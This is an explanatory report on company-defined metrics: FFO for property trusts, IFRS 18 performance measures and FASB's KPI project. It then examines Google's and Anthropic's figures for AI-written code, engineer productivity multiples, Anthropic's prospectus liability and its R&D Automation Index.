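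A private definition doesn't excuse a misleading figure. Even where Presto's rate was correct by its own definition, investors did not know that the definition ignored the workers who entered the orders. A claim without a number can also be false. A single order entered by a person is enough to contradict "eliminating human order taking." Wells Fargo told investors that it sold according to customers' needs while its leaders knew of widespread gaming. That promise sounds like ordinary advertising, but the bank presented it as a fact about how it operated.

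Some precise numbers are still hard to challenge, such as a company's estimate of what its staff would have produced without AI. To prove fraud, the authorities would probably have to show that the company did not believe its estimate or had withheld evidence against it. Fraud is easier to prove when a number supposedly comes from measurements that do not exist. Quinn Emanuel cites Kubient, an advertising company that told investors its AI had prevented about 300 percent more fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that there was no data behind the claim.

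The firm advises companies to take particular care with concrete, verifiable metrics. A company can respond by measuring more carefully, but it can also reduce its legal risk by publishing a vaguer claim or leaving a key term undefined, which gives investors less to check.

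## Common rules for company-defined measures: property trusts and IFRS 18

Companies need a common rule to make even their honest figures comparable, and prosecuting false figures does not provide one. Two groups have written such rules. US property trusts agreed on a single definition, which nearly all the listed ones use. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) sets the rules that listed companies follow in Europe and much of the rest of the world. It lets companies define their own measures, but from 2027 it requires them to explain some of these measures in an audited note.

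### Why property trusts wanted another measure

A real estate investment trust (REIT) typically owns buildings, rents them out and pays most of its taxable income to shareholders. Under GAAP it must depreciate the buildings, counting part of their purchase price as an expense every year. Depreciation works well for a delivery van, which loses value fairly predictably. But Nareit's *2002 FFO White Paper* (2002) points out that property values rise and fall with the market. A well-kept building may be worth more after twenty years than when the trust bought it.

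Nareit, the trusts' trade body, therefore defined "funds from operations" (FFO) in 1991, after consulting its members, accounting firms and people who used the trusts' accounts:

FFO = net income + real estate depreciation and amortization − gains on property sales + losses on property sales

Nareit's current definition also adds back certain write-downs of property and removes gains and losses that arise when a trust gains or loses control of a property business.

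Suppose two trusts own similar buildings, and each earns $20 million a year in rent after running costs and interest. Trust A bought its buildings long ago for $200 million, and Trust B recently paid $400 million. Both depreciate their buildings over 40 years. Trust A also sells a small building at a gain of $8 million.

| $ million | Trust A | Trust B |
|---|---|---|
| Rent after running costs and interest | 20 | 20 |
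| Depreciation | −5 | −10 |
| Gain on sale | +8 | 0 |
| **Net income** | **23** | **10** |
| Depreciation added back | +5 | +10 |
| Gain removed | −8 | 0 |
| **FFO** | **20** | **20** |

Trust A's net income is more than twice Trust B's, although their buildings are equally profitable. FFO removes this difference.

It also removes a real cost, because buildings wear out. If Trust A has to spend $6 million on a new roof and lifts, it adds the cost to the value of its property and depreciates it over the following years. FFO adds that depreciation back, so the $6 million never lowers FFO. Nareit has always said that FFO does not measure cash or the ability to pay dividends. Yet trusts about to sell shares used FFO forecasts in their prospectuses to justify their planned dividends. Nareit conceded that this had caused "understandable confusion and criticism".

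### How Nareit tightened the definition

The 1991 definition did not specify which amortization to add back, so the costs that trusts added back varied widely. Analysts objected that some of these costs had nothing to do with property. Office software, for example, becomes outdated just as quickly at a property trust as anywhere else. Nareit agreed and urged its members to add back only costs specific to real estate.

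One-off costs were harder to deal with. In 1995 Nareit let trusts exclude significant non-recurring events from FFO if including them would distort comparisons over time. Trusts applied this exception so differently that Nareit withdrew it in 1999. From January 2000, a trust that paid $3 million to settle a lawsuit had to count the payment, however unusual it was. Trusts could still exclude only the few items that GAAP classed as extraordinary and a few other accounting categories.

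Nareit gave up some information to make trusts' figures comparable. Excluding genuine one-off costs can be reasonable, but each trust had to judge for itself which costs qualified, whereas depreciation of buildings is already recorded in the accounts.

### How the SEC came to accept it

In its 1973 release on performance measures, the SEC had encouraged industries to develop standard terms, and Nareit cited that release in support of FFO. In June 2003, a few months after Regulation G took effect, the SEC's staff named FFO as an example of a non-GAAP measure. According to Nareit, trusts have since been allowed to publish FFO per share if they use Nareit's definition and reconcile the result to net income.

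The staff confirmed this in May 2016, when they accepted Nareit's definition "in effect as of May 17, 2016" (Nareit, 2016). Because of that date, Nareit could not loosen the definition later and assume that the SEC still accepted it. A trust that modifies the measure must meet the ordinary conditions of Item 10(e), according to Deloitte's *4.12 Presentation of Funds From Operations*. The common version is therefore safer to publish, even though Nareit cannot impose it and describes its recommendations as guidelines.

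Nareit found in 2014 that over 95 percent of listed property-owning trusts reported FFO according to its definition (*2015 Year End Reporting Reminders*, 2016), but small differences remained. In 2015 the SEC's staff objected that some trusts calculated FFO for all their investors and others only for ordinary shareholders, often without clearly labelling which. Nareit (2018) also lets each trust choose whether to include gains on assets outside its main business, such as spare land, in FFO, as long as it discloses the choice and the amount.

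The 95 percent figure measures how many trusts follow the formula, not how reliably FFO predicts their future results. Nareit, which has an interest in the success of its own definition, states that investors have confirmed the measure's benefits. A stronger test would compare how well FFO predicted later cash flow before and after January 2000, when trusts lost the freedom to exclude one-off costs. The stricter definition might predict cash flow better. If trusts had mostly used that freedom honestly, it might instead predict cash flow less well, while making the trusts easier to compare.

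### The return of the adjusted figure

Many trusts now publish their own figure beside the standard one, under names such as "core FFO", "adjusted FFO" (AFFO) or "funds available for distribution". Morrison Foerster's *Frequently Asked Questions About Real Estate Investment Trusts* lists typical adjustments, including spending on buildings, share-based pay, acquisition costs and losses from repaying debt early. The law firm notes that both the names and the adjustments vary.

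Some of these adjustments correct a weakness of FFO. If Trust A deducts the $6 million for its roof and lifts, its adjusted FFO is $14 million. If Trust B's newer buildings need only $1 million of work, its adjusted FFO is $19 million. The trusts' FFO figures are equal, so a reader can't see this difference in building costs without the adjustment. Other adjustments, such as excluding acquisition costs, bring back the one-off exclusions that Nareit had banned from FFO.

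Nareit declined to define adjusted FFO in 2002 and again in 2018. Both times it said that companies and investors did not agree enough on what to adjust, and that no single measure of distributable cash would suit every trust. It asks trusts to reconcile their own version with both standard FFO and the nearest GAAP figure. Property trusts therefore still report their own measures, but the common definition of FFO gives readers a shared figure to check them against.

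### What IFRS 18 requires

The IASB's standard IFRS 18 covers companies in every industry, and no single formula would suit them all. The board published a draft in December 2019 and the final standard in April 2024. The standard applies to annual periods beginning on or after 1 January 2027, and companies may adopt it earlier.

The standard introduces a required subtotal called operating profit, so that companies' adjustments to it start from a figure with a common definition. It then sets rules for management-defined performance measures (MPMs). According to the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements* (2024), a figure is an MPM if it meets all of these conditions:

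- It is a subtotal of income and expenses.
- The company uses it in public communications outside its financial statements.
- It communicates management's view of the company's financial performance.
- IFRS rules neither require it nor specifically exempt it.

The company must disclose all its MPMs in a single note to the accounts. For each one, it must explain what the MPM is meant to show, why management considers it useful and how it is calculated. It must also reconcile the measure to the nearest subtotal defined by IFRS, and give the effect of each adjustment on tax and on the outside owners of its subsidiaries. The company must state that the measure reflects management's view and may not be comparable with similar measures at other companies.

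If the company changes, adds or drops a measure, it must explain what changed and why, and restate the earlier figures shown for comparison unless that is impracticable. The SEC's 2020 guidance on metrics has no such rule for dropped measures.

The IFRS Foundation's *Illustrative Examples on IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements* show such a note for an invented manufacturer, XYZ Group. Its reconciliation of operating profit comes to this:

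| Million currency units | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | 51.8 | 57.0 |
| Impairment losses (write-downs of assets) | +1.5 | +6.1 |
| Litigation | +3.5 | 0 |
| Restructuring | 0 | +3.8 |
| Gains on selling property and equipment | 0 | −1.8 |
| **Adjusted operating profit** | **56.8** | **65.1** |

XYZ removes gains as well as losses, which Trump Hotels did not do in 1999, but the adjustments still raise XYZ's growth from 10 to 15 percent.

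A company that ignores tax when it adjusts profit after tax could add back more than a cost took away. The restructuring cost XYZ 3.8 million before tax but reduced its tax bill by 0.6 million, at the 15.5 percent rate of the country where it closed its factories. XYZ may therefore add back only 3.2 million. The write-downs brought no tax relief, so XYZ adds them back in full.

### What the audit can and cannot check

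The auditor has to examine the note because it is part of the financial statements. The auditor can check whether XYZ recorded 3.8 million of restructuring costs, applied the right tax rate and calculated the measure as it described.

The auditor does not decide whether adjusted operating profit is the best measure of XYZ's performance, and the invented note shows how much the company can decide for itself. XYZ says it adjusts for items it does not expect to arise again for several years, yet it wrote down research and development assets in both years, by 1.5 and 1.6 million. In a report filed with the SEC, calling the second write-down non-recurring would fail the two-year test. XYZ also generally treats the costs of employee claims and regulatory violations as non-recurring because it has measures in place to prevent them. Investors who read the note can at least see these choices and reject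 them.

The definition of an MPM also excludes many common figures because they are not subtotals of income and expenses. These include free cash flow (usually cash from operations minus spending on equipment and buildings), ratios such as return on equity (profit divided by the shareholders' stake), and user counts. A company can therefore publish an audited explanation of its adjusted profit and an unaudited user count in the same annual report.

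### The stalled American project

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US GAAP, asked about financial KPIs in a general consultation in June 2021. It received diverse answers and added a research project in May 2022, according to its *Financial Key Performance Indicators for Business Entities (Financial KPIs)* (2024). In November 2024, FASB's staff published an invitation to comment on whether FASB should standardize some of these measures, and whether it should require or permit companies to disclose them in their financial statements, according to Deloitte's *FASB Requests Feedback on Financial KPIs for Business Entities* (2024).

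The staff defined a financial KPI as any financial measure that a company derives from its accounts but does not present in its GAAP statements. This is broader than an MPM, but it too leaves out operating metrics:

| Figure | IFRS 18 note | FASB research |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating profit | Yes | Yes |
| Free cash flow | No | Yes |
| Return on equity | No | Yes |
| Same-store sales | No | No |
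| Number of subscribers | No | No |

A count of AI-written code would fall outside both.

FASB's *Financial KPIs for Business Entities* (2025) shows that the share of companies filing with the SEC that reported at least one of 12 common non-GAAP measures rose from 26 percent in 2013 to 53 percent in 2022. In the S&P 500, it rose from 65 to 85 percent. The staff also examined a sample of companies that published EBITDA and found that they did not define earnings, interest, depreciation or amortization consistently, even though the name seems to spell out the formula.

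The staff proposed two approaches, which resemble those of Nareit and the IASB. In the first, FASB would define selected measures such as EBITDA or free cash flow. Respondents who expected no benefit from this outnumbered those who expected one, and many wanted any disclosure to be optional. In the second, companies would move their own measures into the notes. Many respondents opposed this because of the cost and the difficulty of auditing such measures, and because companies might make fewer voluntary disclosures. A few thought it would make the figures more reliable.

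Only three of the 37 comment letters came from investors and their advocates, while seven came from companies, seven from trade groups and nine from practitioners. Yet the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, reported in 2025 that its survey had placed financial KPIs among investors' priorities for FASB, as in earlier consultations. Bloomberg Tax's *Auditors, Investors Debate Formalizing Company Earnings Metrics* reports that the institute asked FASB to define the most widely used measures industry by industry and make them compulsory. The institute also argued that the lack of comparability affects executives' pay, because most public companies base pay partly on non-GAAP measures. By contrast, a committee of financial executives asked FASB not to prioritize new disclosures of this kind before a thorough study of costs and benefits, according to FEI Daily's *CCR Responds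 to the FASB's Invitation to Comment (ITC)*.

In September 2025 the board discussed the subject and took no formal action. Board member Marsha Hunt asked, "What is the problem we're trying to fix?", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accounting Board Skeptical It Should Rein in Unofficial Metrics* (2025). In March 2026 FASB's chair, Richard Jones, said the board aimed to evaluate the remaining requests from its 2025 consultation by the end of September, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Accounting Board’s To-Do List Refresh Set for September Deadline* (2026).

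### What made a common rule possible

Even the two successful routes were slow:

| | Starting point | Later steps | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds from operations | Definition in 1991 | One-off exclusions end in 2000; SEC staff recognize the measure in 2003 | 12 years to recognition |
| IFRS 18 | Draft in December 2019 | Final standard in April 2024; in force from January 2027 | 7 years from draft to force |
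| FASB's KPI project | Consultation in June 2021 | Research from 2022; invitation to comment in 2024 | No formal action after 4 years |

Companies and investors first had to agree on what to measure. The property trusts show this most clearly, because the same trade body, Nareit, made two attempts at a common measure for the same investors. People broadly agreed that depreciation distorted the trusts' results, and every trust already had the amounts needed to calculate FFO in its accounts. They did not agree on what adjusted FFO should measure, and Nareit never defined it. IFRS 18 requires less agreement because it fixes the starting subtotal and leaves the adjustments to each company.

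Investors also had to want to compare companies. Nareit hoped they would divide a trust's share price by its FFO, as they do with other companies' share prices and earnings, and that ratio is useful only if trusts calculate FFO in the same way. In 2017 Nareit defined a second measure, a version of EBITDA for property companies, which its *EBITDAre Whitepaper* (2017) explains would help generalist investors, who knew EBITDA better than FFO. The investors the IASB heard from found company-defined measures useful but were concerned that they could not see how companies calculated them. A note explaining the calculation can address that concern without a common formula.

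Finally, a common rule needed a body with the authority to set it. Nareit could write a definition but relied on the SEC's acceptance to give it regulatory weight. The IASB's standards bind companies wherever national law adopts them. FASB has similar authority over US accounts, so its lack of progress shows that authority is not enough when companies resist and board members doubt there is a problem.

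Companies' interests probably explain part of the difference. Adding back depreciation raises almost every trust's reported result, so the trusts had a reason to promote FFO themselves. A common definition of EBITDA would lower the figure some companies now publish, so those companies have little reason to ask for one.

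## AI-written code: figures from Google and Anthropic, up to the Anthropic prospectus

AI developers publish figures on the percentage of new code that AI wrote and on how much code each engineer produces compared with an earlier period. Google has published the first kind, and Anthropic has published both. Since no accounting standard covers these figures, each company decides what to count.

### Google's share of new code

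In October 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of all new code at the company, and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. Google later put the figure at 50 percent and then at 75 percent.

By April 2025 Pichai was describing the figure differently. He recalled it as the share of checked-in code (code saved to the company's shared store) that involved people accepting AI suggestions, and said it was now well over 30 percent. That share can be higher than the share of code that AI generated. If an engineer submits a 100-line change in which 20 lines came from accepted AI suggestions, AI generated 20 percent of the lines, but the whole change involved AI.

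Google's researchers had used a narrower measure in June 2024, for the tool that completes code as an engineer types:

AI share = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + characters typed by hand)

This share was 50 percent, about twice the figure Pichai gave four months later. Both figures can be right, because the formula leaves out pasted code and code that other programs produce, which makes the total smaller and AI's share larger. So a Google figure of 50 percent does not necessarily mean twice as much AI-written code as a figure of 25 percent.

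In 2024 engineers mostly accepted short completions while typing, but an AI agent can now write a whole change for an engineer to approve. Google's figures of 25, 50 and 75 percent are comparable only if it counted both kinds of work by the same rule.

Even a consistent share would not show how much code a company produces:

total code = hand-written code ÷ (1 − AI share)

If engineers write as much by hand as before, a rise in the AI share from 25 to 75 percent means the company produces three times as much code. If the total stays the same, it means engineers write a third as much by hand. The share is the same in both cases, so readers need a figure for the volume of code to tell them apart.

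### The 80 and 90 percent at Anthropic

Anthropic reported in its June 2026 article *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May. Before the company released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated the share at 90 percent or more. According to a footnote, their estimate included scripts and experimental code, while the 80 percent covers only lines merged to production, the code that runs the company's products and systems. An engineer may discard a script after using it to draw one chart, so the narrower figure is a closer measure of lasting work.

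The footnote also gives two reasons why the 80 percent may be too low. The system that attributes lines to Claude misses some of them, and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include some that no person wrote by hand, such as code that other programs generate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic merges 1,000 lines and attributes 820 of them, or 82 percent, to Claude. Of the other 180, Claude wrote 40 that the system missed, other programs generated 60, and people wrote 80. If the missed lines are credited to Claude and the program-generated lines are excluded, Claude wrote 860 of 940 lines, or 91 percent. Claude's share of the same code can therefore be 82 or 91 percent, even without counting any scripts.

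Like a reconciliation without amounts, the footnote gives the reasons the two figures differ, but not how much of the gap comes from scripts and how much from attribution. It still gives more information than Google's statements to investors did.

### Eight times as much code

The same article states that engineers now produce eight times as much code, and describes this figure in two ways. The prospectus later used a third wording:

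| | June article, opening | June article, main text | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple | 8 | 8 | More than 45 |
| Whose output | Engineers "on average" | The "typical engineer" | Average per engineer |
| What they did | Shipped code | Merged code | Contributed code |
| Rate | Per quarter | Per day | Per day |
| Recent period | "Today" | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Baseline | 2021–2025 | 2024 | 2024 |

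According to Anthropic, lines merged per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. The 2021–2025 average is therefore higher than the 2024 level, so the same output should be a smaller multiple of that average than of the 2024 level. For example, if the 2025 average was twice the earlier level and each year counts equally, the five-year average is 1.2 times the 2024 level. Output at eight times the 2024 level would then be only about 6.7 times the five-year average.

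Both statements can be true after rounding. If the exact multiples were 8.4 and 7.6, for example, the five-year average would be about 11 percent above the 2024 level, and 2025 output would be about 53 percent above the 2024 level. If output rose much more than that in 2025, one of the statements is wrong. The difference is small compared with an eightfold increase, but it would not have arisen if the company had used a single definition of its metric.

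More importantly, Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It also says it does not reward people for the number of lines they write, which makes its engineers less likely to pad their code to reach a target, the way Wells Fargo's staff padded their sales.

### From 8 to 45

In an amended version of its prospectus, Anthropic states that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to the codebase in September, according to Business Standard. The prospectus also gives a multiple of 45 for the average daily volume of code per engineer.

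Mint, in an article from Barron's, shortened this to say that "the average Anthropic engineer" contributed 45 times as much code per day. In the filing, "average" describes the volume of code, presumably the total divided by the number of engineers. Readers could easily take "the average engineer" to mean a typical engineer, whose output may be much lower than that average.

If the figures of 8 and 45 measure the same thing, code per engineer rose eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, then another 5.6-fold in a single quarter. Engineers may really have contributed that much more code, or Anthropic may have counted more kinds of code or switched from reporting a typical engineer's output to reporting the average.

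Some evidence supports a real increase in output. Business Standard also reports from the filing that the value of Claude usage inside Anthropic, at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. At a steady pace, that value would have doubled every month, an eightfold rise each quarter. A 5.6-fold rise in code is plausible by comparison. But staff also use Claude for experiments, training data and safety audits, and a switch to more expensive models would raise the value of usage without producing more code.

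Counting more kinds of code could explain part of the jump. The undefined term "contribution" in the October filing could include the scripts and experiments that the 80 percent left out. The two shares from June give a rough estimate of their effect. Suppose Claude wrote 80 percent of production code and all scripts and experimental code. For its overall share to be 90 percent, scripts and experiments must make up half of all code. Counting them would then double the current volume and raise the multiple from 8 to at most 16, or less if the 2024 baseline also included that year's scripts.

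However, the word "contributed" is weak evidence of a wider count, because Anthropic had already used it in June in the description of a chart of the code each person contributed per quarter.

Switching from the typical engineer to the average could raise the figure substantially, because a few people who run many agents at once can produce most of the code. Suppose ten engineers each contributed one unit of code a day in 2024, and now nine of them contribute 8 units each and the tenth contributes 378. The median engineer produces 8 times as much as before, but the average is 45 times as high. This example is extreme, since one person produces 84 percent of the code. The June article's opening also counts against this explanation, because it gives the figure of 8 for engineers "on average".

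Two milder changes could together have the same effect. If a wider count raised the multiple from 8 to 16, and the average engineer contributed 2.8 times as much as the typical one, the result would be about 45 without any increase in output since the second quarter. The published figures therefore cannot show how much of the jump came from output, though the heavy growth in usage means some of it probably did. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the second-quarter figure on the same basis as the 45.

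This case differs from Twitter's change of metric in 2019 because there is no sign that growth in the old measure had slowed. Anthropic also kept 2024 as the baseline, which makes the two figures look like points in one series, though they may not be.

The prospectus's figures for Claude's share of code and for the volume of code are also hard to reconcile if both count lines. If an engineer's output is 45 times its 2024 level and Claude wrote exactly 90 percent of it, the other 10 percent is 4.5 times the engineer's entire 2024 output, nearly all of which was written without Claude. Yet the filing describes engineers who increasingly direct and review Claude's work and write less of the code line by line, so they can hardly be writing 4.5 times as much by hand.

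The "more than" in the filing may explain the discrepancy. If Claude's share was 98 percent, the remainder falls to 0.9 units. Other programs may also have generated much of the unattributed code, as the June footnote suggests. Or the 90 percent may be a share of changes, not lines, in which case a one-line correction by a person counts as much as a thousand-line change by Claude. Any of these would reconcile the two figures, but each implies a different amount of code still written by people.

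It is also unclear whether Claude's share grew between May and September. "More than 80 percent" and "more than 90 percent" are both lower limits, so they are consistent with either an actual increase from 89 to 91 percent or a return to the broader count that Anthropic's leaders had used.

### What a prospectus changes

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a figure in a prospectus riskier for a company than the same figure in an article. It lets buyers of the shares sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a false statement of a material fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive or was careless. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable unless they show they investigated properly. A buyer who sued over the June article under the general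 ban on misleading investors would normally have to prove that the company knew the figure was misleading or was reckless about it.

The figure of 45 describes the past, so company records can prove it right or wrong once someone establishes what counts as a contribution. If the company's definition is defensible, a buyer who sued would have a better chance by claiming that Anthropic left something out than by disputing the figure. For example, if Anthropic knew that a broader way of counting contributions had produced most of the increase since the second quarter, a court might find that it should have told investors. There is no evidence that this happened.

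Anthropic qualifies other claims with "we believe", including the claim that internal use of Claude keeps accelerating its development. US courts treat such sentences as opinions. They can still mislead if the company doesn't hold the opinion or conceals facts that undermine its basis, but proving this is harder than proving that a count is wrong.

Buyers must also have lost money to recover damages, and Section 11 generally measures the loss from the offering price, which was $83 for Anthropic. According to Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026), the shares rose 17 percent on the first day of trading and fell 8.5 percent on the second, which left them at about $89. At that price a buyer has nothing to claim, even if a figure in the prospectus is false. A lawsuit becomes a serious threat only if the shares fall well below $83.

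The SEC's 2020 guidance on metrics applies to the part of a prospectus in which managers explain the company's results. Anthropic explains why it considers the 45 useful but does not say what a contribution is, so the filing falls short of the clear definition that the SEC generally expects there. If the company placed the figure only in the description of its business, the guidance would not directly apply, although Section 11 still would.

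The count also falls outside the audit. Underwriters usually ask the auditor for a letter confirming that other numbers in the prospectus agree with the accounting records, but those records do not include any count of code. Infobae traces the 90 percent figure to internal records that the filing describes as unverified. That warning makes the claim more honest, but it would not excuse a figure the company knew to be false.

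The underwriters had their own reason to check, because having investigated is their defence if they are sued. They may have had little time to do so. Khaleej Times reports that people close to the offering complained about a compressed timetable and rushed approval of documents. These people spoke anonymously and did not mention the code figures. Anthropic also told some of its 22 underwriters to assign no more than four bankers each, though the banks reportedly found a way around the limit.

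### Seven drafts and the SEC's letters

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a first draft of the prospectus, the same month it published the eightfold figure. SEC staff review such drafts and send the company comments. The drafts became public with the October filing, and Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares all seven versions.

In the article, a lawyer who takes companies public finds that the claims became more modest. Anthropic deleted a claim that its growth was the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history. It also replaced an annualized revenue figure, which it had divided by the number of employees, with the revenue it had recorded over the previous twelve months. The lawyer attributes the edits to SEC comments, which he has not seen but considers familiar from other growth companies. He mentions no change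 to the code figures.

National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, which also compares the drafts, cautions that a company may change its wording because its business has changed or by its own choice. The letters will show what the staff asked, but the SEC's *Filing Review Process* states that the staff publish them no sooner than 20 business days after completing a review. If the review ended when Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November 2026, the letters could appear on 17 December at the earliest. If the staff asked about the word "contribution", that would show they considered the code figure important enough to need a definition.

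Anthropic defined another of its metrics precisely in the same document. Run-rate revenue projects recent sales over a full year:

run-rate revenue = usage fees of the last 28 days × 13 + monthly subscription fees × 12

If customers paid $4 billion for usage in 28 days and $0.5 billion in monthly subscriptions, run-rate revenue would be $58 billion. According to Legal 500, Anthropic warns in the filing that run-rate revenue is neither GAAP revenue nor a forecast, that sales vary around the holidays, and that the figure includes revenue from customers it later cuts off for violating its usage policy. Mint reports that customers violating Anthropic's terms brought in an estimated 5 to 7 percent of the company's 2026 revenue.

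Investors can judge how far to trust run-rate revenue because its formula and known distortions are public. Anthropic could have explained its count of AI-written code in the same way. It may have put less effort into defining that count because investors value a company by its revenue, not its lines of code. Although run-rate revenue was well defined, its October value was still blank in the amendment of 2 November, according to National Law Review.

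The offering went ahead before the SEC's letters could be made public, so investors who bought in it had the code figures but not the SEC's questions about the prospectus. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 on 10 November, then priced the shares above it and increased their number to about 980 million. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion.

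### More code and more results

Code matters to a company only if it leads to something useful, such as a better product or a finished experiment. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

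The gap widens at each step from activity to releases to use. A developer controls how much code to write, but a release also needs testing and a decision that the product is ready, and downloads depend on whether people want the product. Much of a research laboratory's code, unlike a software company's, serves experiments that no customer downloads. The results are therefore better evidence that code volume overstates output in general than of how much it does so at Anthropic.

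Anthropic's own article describes one cause. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, holds that the parts of a process that do not speed up limit the whole:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time that goes to the faster part, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose writing code took 40 percent of an engineer's time. If AI makes the coding 8 times as fast, the engineer finishes the whole job 1.54 times as fast. If AI makes it 45 times as fast, the engineer finishes 1.64 times as fast. Raising the coding speedup from 8 to 45 can therefore make little difference to how soon a project is finished, even if every line of code is useful.

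Anthropic identified human code review as a new bottleneck in June, when the multiple was still 8. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would now be responsible for 4,500. To read them all in an eight-hour day, the engineer would have to read more than nine lines a minute without a break.

The company has partly automated this step too, and a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. In a test on past changes, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so this is an improvement, but the other two thirds would have passed both human and Claude review.

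The additional code could also be worse. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not all agreed. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. This counts against the idea that engineers were simply merging more bad code. But another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and a session that needed no correction can still produce code that nobody uses.

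Faster coding also changes which tasks people take on. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic cites them as an example of work that would not otherwise have been done. Engineers normally do the most valuable tasks first. Suppose the first task of the day is worth $1,000 and each later task is worth half as much as the one before. An engineer who completes eight tasks instead of one produces eight times as much work but only about twice as much value.

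The volume of code has risen outside Anthropic too. According to the company's article, GitHub, where most of the world's software projects keep their code, recorded about one billion commits (saved changes) in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the 2025 rate. This isn't a figure per engineer, but it suggests that part of Anthropic's increase reflects tools anyone can buy rather than an advantage of its own.

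Anthropic's revenue per employee is a rough outcome to compare with its code per engineer. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, according to Business Standard. Infobae reports that the company had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026. Quarterly revenue per employee therefore rose about 15-fold, a third as much as code per engineer. Most of that growth probably came from demand for Claude and from computing capacity, neither of which code per engineer measures. According to an analysis that Infobae cites, the filing's productivity figures also do not prove a causal link.

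The quarterly figures for 2026 do not support a close link either. Revenue rose almost 150 percent from the first quarter to the second, from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. In the third quarter, for which Anthropic reports the 45, revenue grew by 47 percent to $16.96 billion. The Tech Portal reports that an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million that quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth to competition from OpenAI and user dissatisfaction with several Claude models, and mentions claims of a seasonal dip. Code written in the summer may also not bring in revenue until later, especially if it went into models that Anthropic had not yet released.

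## Measures of research automation at Anthropic and OpenAI

Besides writing code, AI researchers choose problems, design experiments and decide which results to trust. A count of lines of code doesn't measure these other tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much of this wider work AI now does.

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The post also covers how the company oversees its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) and how it divides its computing power.

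### How the R&D Automation Index works

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes its name from a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations down into tasks. It does the same for AI research, with over sixty tasks such as watching a training run for faults, and rates how far current AI automates each one:

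| Automation level | Name | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Nothing useful | All the work |
| AL1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text | Work as they did before |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
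| AL4 | Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the result |
| AL5 | Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI called its ratings quite subjective and its task list a first attempt. Anthropic kept the scale but built a task list from its own records. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the steps:

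1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
2. It grouped them into a tree with 542 nodes, of which 378 are the most specific kinds of task.
3. Claude investigated how these tasks were carried out and how much of the work AI did.
4. A separate Claude then assigned the automation levels.

In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the measured work. More than 90 percent was at "collaborates" or higher, which includes the 26 percent, so more than 64 percent was at "collaborates" itself. Claude did none of the measured work autonomously.

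That zero depends partly on how strictly Anthropic interprets the top level. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an autonomous AI would have to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without a person. Epoch AI's definition allows a little human involvement and does not require the AI to find the problem.

News reports differ on the starting value. Mint, citing Anthropic's post, gives less than 1 percent in February, as do IT之家 and Business Today. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1 percent in March. February is better supported as the starting month of the company's comparison, so the rise took place over six months. The March figure could also be correct, as a later value in the same series.

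### What could move the 26 percent

A share of work depends on how much each task counts. Suppose a laboratory does only three kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Tasks a month | Staff hours a month | Automation level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing analysis scripts | 600 | 100 | AL4 |
| Fixing failed training runs | 300 | 300 | AL3 |
| Choosing the next experiments | 100 | 600 | AL2 |

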